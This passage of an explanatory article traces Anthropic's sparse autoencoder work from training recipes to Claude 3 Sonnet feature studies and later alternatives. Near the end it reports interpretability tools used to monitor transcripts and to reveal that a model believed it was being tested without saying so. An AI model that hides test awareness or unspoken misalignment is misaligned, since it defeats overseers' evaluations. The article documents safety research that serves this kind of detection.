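The new SAEs did better on the team's standard measures, preserving more of the layer's contribution for the same number of active features, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret. Many more of them fired frequently, with the most frequent firing on over 10% of tokens. Varying both settings of the penalty and adjusting the SAE's design did not help.

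One possible explanation is that L1's penalty on strong activations usefully holds down features that are active too often. In its simplest form, this theory implies that a strong enough tanh penalty should also remove the frequent features, but the team did not see that. They set the approach aside without knowing why it had failed. They were more hopeful about work by Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey, who corrected shrinkage by training some of the SAE's weights further with no sparsity penalty.

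The failure matters beyond this one penalty because the team tuned its SAEs using measures of accuracy and sparsity, since judging interpretability is slow. Here both measures improved while the features got worse.

### The April 2024 recipe

Anthropic's April 2024 update described a revised training method by Conerly, Templeton, Bricken, Marcus and Henighan. Its most important change, in their view, was to let feature directions have any length and include that length in the penalty. If dᵢ is the i-th column of the decoder, the loss becomes

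loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Halving fᵢ and doubling dᵢ leaves the penalty unchanged, so the 2023 rule that every direction have length 1 is no longer needed. Bricken proposed the idea and first tried it in a related setting. Conerly and Templeton then confirmed that it improved these SAEs.

The recipe also raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training and reduced the learning rate to zero over the last 20%. It did not use resampling or ghost grads, neither of which lowered the loss further. At the end of training, fewer than 1% of features were dead, meaning they had not fired on 10 million samples. The team had trained dictionaries of several million features without trouble, whereas large dictionaries trained with the 2023 method often had many dead or nearly identical features.

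The team generally adopted a change if it consistently reduced the loss by at least 1%, or if it simplified training without raising the loss. The tanh experiment had just shown that low loss does not guarantee useful features, and the team acknowledged that this work did not address that problem.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so on a limited budget, a larger dictionary must be trained for fewer steps. Jack Lindsey, Conerly, Templeton, Marcus and Henighan studied this trade-off on a four-layer model. Lindsey, Conerly and Henighan then ran the scaling experiments for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

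They trained SAEs with many combinations of size and steps, and found the lowest loss for each budget C. The results approximately followed power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another:

loss ∝ C^(−α)  features ∝ C^a  steps ∝ C^b

Because compute is proportional to features times steps, a and b must add up to about 1. The best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so a was larger than b. If a were 0.6, for example, 100 times as much compute would be best used on about 16 times as many features and 6 times as many steps. The best learning rate also fell approximately as a power of the amount of compute, so the team could estimate it for large runs from small ones.

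These laws describe how to minimize the loss, but Templeton and colleagues had little confidence that their loss was the best stand-in for interpretability. They used λ = 5 because dictionaries with low loss at that setting tended to have interpretable features.

The team trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Sonnet's residual stream, the running sum of its layers' outputs. This took less compute than using a layer's neurons, because the residual stream has fewer dimensions. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, but many features were dead.

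| Features trained | Dead | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about 4.3 times as many live features. Almost 22 million of its features never fired in the test sample.

These figures are very different from the "less than 1%" reported a month earlier, even though both counts used about 10 million tokens to define a dead feature. The recipe may not have transferred well to Sonnet, which is much larger than the small transformers for which the April update gave detailed results. The team had also warned in April that its choice of starting weights worked less well as dictionaries grew, and might cause problems at sufficiently large sizes. But dictionary size alone does not explain the difference, because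 the 4-million-feature dictionary was within the range that the team had said worked without trouble.

Some of the "dead" features may only have been rare. A feature that fires on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens. A larger dictionary should contain more rare features, so the live counts could be somewhat too low. Rarity seems unlikely to account for most of the 22 million dead features.

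Dead features, the problem ghost grads were meant to solve, were common again in the Sonnet results. The team had dropped ghost grads partly because few features were dying, but in the largest dictionary the share of dead features was now above Jermyn and Templeton's break-even point. Ghost grads might still not have helped, since their early results on larger models were weak. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

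Jermyn is absent from the paper's credits for infrastructure and training algorithms. His work on that paper was on interpreting the features.

### Later methods

Another group's results suggested that large dictionaries need not have many dead features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used k-sparse autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest activations for each input and set the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features directly, so sparsity doesn't require an L1 penalty. With some further modifications, few features died even in the group's largest dictionaries.

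Jermyn, Conerly, Hoagy Cunningham, Templeton, Lindsey and Basil Hosmer instead published a new recipe in Anthropic's January 2025 update. It replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had used in SAEs in 2024. JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a learned threshold, then outputs the input unchanged, so it can filter out weak interference without reducing strong activations.

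The recipe also brought back the tanh penalty, in the form

λ Σᵢ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

For a feature of size 0.5, the tanh is already 0.96, so the penalty nearly counts active features regardless of their strength. The authors did not explain why the penalty was now acceptable. JumpReLU is one possible reason, since the 2024 experiments used SAEs without learned thresholds.

Two other parts of the recipe deal with dead features. The first, which the authors call the pre-act loss, is a very small penalty on every feature that does not fire. Like ghost grads, it gives inactive features a gradient, but it does not require a second run of the SAE. It also does not steer features towards the reconstruction error, though the ordinary loss can do that once they start to fire. The authors found the pre-act loss extremely helpful.

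The second is the choice of starting biases, which the recipe sets so that about 10,000 features fire on each input at first, whatever the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 34 million, each feature would start by firing about 3,000 times in 10 million tokens. The sparsity penalty then increases over the whole of training, rather than over the first 5% as in the April 2024 recipe, so features have much longer to become useful before the pressure to switch off reaches full strength. The authors had not tested every choice separately, so it is hard to tell how much each one helps. The byline does not show which choices Jermyn worked on.

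## What did Jermyn find about features in larger models?

The one-layer transformer studied in 2023 had features for fairly shallow patterns, such as a writing system or a common word in a certain kind of text. Jermyn, Tom Conerly, Bricken and Templeton looked for deeper ones in "Features in an 8-layer Model", a note in Anthropic's January 2024 update. They applied dictionary learning to the neuron activations of an eight-layer transformer and examined what activated the features in different layers.

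Features in the final layer looked much like those in the one-layer model. They fired in simple situations, often on a single token, and predicted plausible next tokens. They included features for Hebrew, Swedish, email spam and LaTeX. This similarity makes sense because in both cases no later layers can process the features further. Earlier layers had more abstract features. Layer 4 had one for causes of death, and layer 6 had features for conflicts between people and for nonverbal communication. Others fired on a single token only in certain contexts, such as "him" in emotionally intense scenes.

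Jermyn and the other authors had the impression that layers 4 to 6 held the most high-level features, but they did not count carefully. They had mostly searched for features that might matter for safety, so their examples are not a random sample. They compared their labels to a biologist's field notes. A companion note, with Jermyn as the last of seven authors, reported preliminary features from models with billions of parameters. Many of these features fired on the same concept, such as uniqueness, in several languages.

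In the next paper, Templeton and colleagues cited the eight-layer study as one of their reasons for expecting interesting, abstract features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they trained their SAEs.

### Who did what on Claude 3 Sonnet

Jermyn led two of the six sections in the Sonnet paper that have a named lead. "Assessing Feature Interpretability" tests whether the features represent the concepts they seem to represent, and "Feature Survey" describes what the features cover. Jermyn also helped write both sections and the appendix. According to the contribution statement, colleagues ran most of the experiments.

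| Work | Main researchers | Jermyn's credited part |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity ratings | Nick Turner | Guidance, with Chris Olah |
| Comparison with neurons | Jack Lindsey, Trenton Bricken | Section lead and co-writer only |
| Code error feature | Craig Citro, with guidance from Joshua Batson | First drafts of the diagrams |
| Groups of related features | Adam Pearce, Hoagy Cunningham, Callum McDougall, Jermyn | Early exploration, choice of regions to describe, draft diagrams |
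| Coverage of concepts | Hoagy Cunningham | Section lead and co-writer only |
| Famous people | Jermyn | Identified this family of features |
| Code syntax and lists | Jermyn, Lindsey | Joint work on the features, draft diagrams |
| Places | Olah, McDougall | Guidance to McDougall |

### Do the features match their descriptions?

In 2023 the team could check the Arabic feature by counting Arabic characters, but there was no such test for an abstract concept like transit infrastructure. So Turner used Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to rate how well a feature's description matched the text on which it fired. The scale ran from 0, for a description irrelevant to the whole context, to 3, for one that cleanly identified the activating text.

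Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. It rated text that strongly activated a feature as highly consistent with that feature's description. Weaker activations were less specific. For example, the bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues thought this could reflect a real but weaker association, interference between features or a slightly wrong description.

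They chose these four features because they were easy to describe, so the ratings are weak evidence about the typical feature. To study more typical features, Bricken compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Opus predicted activations significantly better for the features than for the neurons in a repeat of the 2023 test. The random features also scored higher than the neurons for specificity.

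Lindsey tested whether the SAE's features were just copies of single neurons by measuring the correlation between the activations of a random subset of features in the smallest dictionary and those of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. So most features are not copies of single neurons, but a low correlation alone doesn't make a feature more meaningful.

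These ratings, like the 2023 rubric, do not measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, they tested the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in every one. This check covers only one famous landmark, which is an easy case, and it cannot rule out absorption in other features.

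### The code error feature

Citro had to test one feature on several texts to work out what it detected. The first was a short Python function that adds two numbers but misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously on the misspelled name, which suggested that it detected typos, perhaps only in Python. But it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, and it did not fire on "rihgt" in English walking directions.

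The description "typos in code" was also too narrow. The feature fired on division by zero and on a request to repeat a message −1 times. In a wider sample of text, it fired on array overflows and on attempts to add a string to a number. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, and suspected that many other features also represent errors.

To find out whether the feature also affects what Sonnet writes, they used feature steering, which fixes a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. At every token, they split the activation vector into the part the SAE can rebuild and the part it misses. They then changed one feature in the first part, left the second part alone, and ran the remaining layers on the sum.

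When the researchers set the feature to three times its maximum observed activation, Sonnet responded to correct code with an invented error message. At −5 times the maximum, it responded to a function with a typo by predicting the output of the correct version. When they also added the symbol that marks a new line of Python, Sonnet rewrote the function without the typo, although this depended on the details of the prompt.

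The steering results are good evidence that the direction is related to errors in Sonnet's own processing, but weaker evidence about how Sonnet normally handles bugs. This is because a ReLU feature can never be negative on its own, and Templeton and colleagues usually had to set features to values outside their observed range to get interesting results.

Lindsey found a feature that is harder to explain by surface patterns. It fired on the names of functions that add, including those that only call another function that adds, but not on the names of functions that multiply. With this feature set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

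Jermyn and Lindsey's simpler code features responded to elements of syntax. Some features found on Python also worked on Java, a related language, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. The code error feature was the team's only concrete example of a code feature that spanned many languages. Jermyn and Lindsey's list features each fired on a particular position in a list, whether the items were numbers, letters or names. They did not fire on the first line of the test prompt, probably because Sonnet's context did not yet indicate that the text contained lists.

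### How much do the dictionaries cover?

The Feature Survey compared the three Sonnet dictionaries. Features with similar directions tended to have related meanings. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a San Francisco park, were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and those for tourist destinations abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still.

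Feature splitting continued at this scale. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. But the larger dictionaries also contained a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. This was an early sign of the incompleteness that Leask and colleagues later measured in GPT-2.

Cunningham tested coverage more systematically by giving Sonnet a short phrase naming each concept and taking the five features that fired most strongly on the phrase's last token. Sonnet then generated explanations of what those features responded to, and a human judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

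Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often it was mentioned. Cunningham examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and found that common concepts nearly always had a feature, while rare ones often did not. For each dictionary, the chance of finding a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had roughly 12 million live features, so its threshold was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens.

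By this rule, a dictionary needs roughly a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data has to grow in proportion. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would then take about 83 times as much data and, because the dictionary would also be about 83 times larger, almost 7,000 times the compute.

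The rule is approximate. Cunningham estimated frequency by searching for each name as a separate word, which counts the verb "lead" along with the metal. The SAEs' training data also resembled Sonnet's, so the test cannot show which dataset's concept frequencies matter. A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

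Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contained. They expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. They also had no ground truth to compare their dictionaries with, so they treated the training loss as only a rough guide to quality.

Another difficulty was that a model may spread a feature over several layers. Using the residual stream partly solves this for the earlier layers, but an SAE in the middle misses what later layers contribute. Jermyn had worked with Templeton, Batson and Olah on a related approach, described in the January 2024 update. They trained sparse models to predict activations at one point in a transformer from those at an earlier point, which makes it easier to trace how one layer's features affect the next. Templeton and colleagues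 expected features spread across layers to be a particular problem for this method too.

### The same features in English and French

Jermyn returned to multilingual features in Anthropic's September 2025 update, in a note with Wes Gurnee. Earlier that year, the team's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had compared the features that fire on a text with those that fire on its translation. The measure was intersection over union, the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either. If 30 features fire on the English text, 30 fire on the French, and 20 of these fire on both, the score is 20/40, or 0.5.

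Jermyn and Gurnee noticed that the score rose with the length of the text and considered two explanations. The score might mostly reflect activations unrelated to meaning, such as weak, spurious ones or those of features for position in the text. Or the model might build up a fuller representation as it reads, and this representation might be shared across languages.

To tell these explanations apart, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of English paragraphs with the first sentences of their French translations, then did the same with the last sentences. Sentences at the end of a paragraph are no longer, on average, than those at the start, so length alone should make no difference. The last sentences usually had the higher score, as the second explanation predicts. They then repeated the comparison with unrelated English and French sentences. This time the first sentences overlapped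 more than the last ones, so the features active late in a paragraph appeared to be more specific to its content.

The comparison of unrelated sentences is weaker evidence than the comparison of translated pairs, because features that mark the beginning of a text could also make first sentences look alike. But such features would reduce the advantage of last sentences in the translated pairs, so they cannot explain the main result. The experiment does not show whether the model represents the meaning of the last sentence itself better or just carries over the paragraph's topic, which both translations share.

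### Are the features useful in practice?

Templeton and colleagues stressed that they had found features that seemed plausibly useful for safety but had not shown that any were. In their most suggestive example, a prompt told Sonnet to forget a word, and Sonnet replied that it had. When they set a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet instead revealed the word and said it could not forget it.

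Lindsey also compared features with simpler directions, made by subtracting the activations for examples without a concept from those for examples with it. Most of these directions failed to steer Sonnet as intended, even where the features succeeded. But Lindsey built each direction from only the few examples used to find the corresponding feature, so the test does not show how SAEs would compare with a method that had plenty of labeled data.

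Critics questioned how much of a model SAEs capture. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available into a model's residual stream cut the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that it is hard to convert the performance loss to compute well, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

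By 2025, Nanda's team had published negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks, which put the features to practical use. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and six others wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had shifted more broadly, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, with empirical tests of progress.

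Anthropic kept using SAEs, and in a June 2026 update called them a valuable tool for studying safety-related behavior. Researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model behaves in a worrying way and look for important active features, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being tested. They can then use these features to monitor other transcripts. SAEs can be useful in this way and still do poorly on tasks where researchers know in advance what to detect, since they can train a detector for it. An SAE is more likely to help when researchers don't know what they are looking for, although Anthropic's experience is not a controlled comparison.

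The same update described two practical problems. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features concern syntax or exact wording. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. In one test, an open model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A Claude model preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. However, it could use them to pick the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

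Anthropic was also developing alternatives. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of features with a written description. One language model turns an activation vector into text, another turns the text back into a vector, and the two train together to reconstruct the original vector accurately. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In its October 2026 update, Anthropic improved another tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

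Others questioned whether researchers need a learned dictionary at all. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argued that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, their colleague at Goodfire, proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Ordinary changes to the architecture of an image model made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where before the layer had seemed almost uninterpretable.

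In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. They chose neurons based on both what makes each one fire and what it contributes to the model's output. Steering open models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

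This work challenges the premise of the Sonnet comparison more than its result. Random neurons scored worse than random features in 2024, but those tests judged neurons by the text that activates them. Better ways of describing neurons could narrow the gap. A fair test would apply those methods to both neurons and SAE features in the same model.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, the agenda behind the SAE papers. It now favored work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behavior and detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words.
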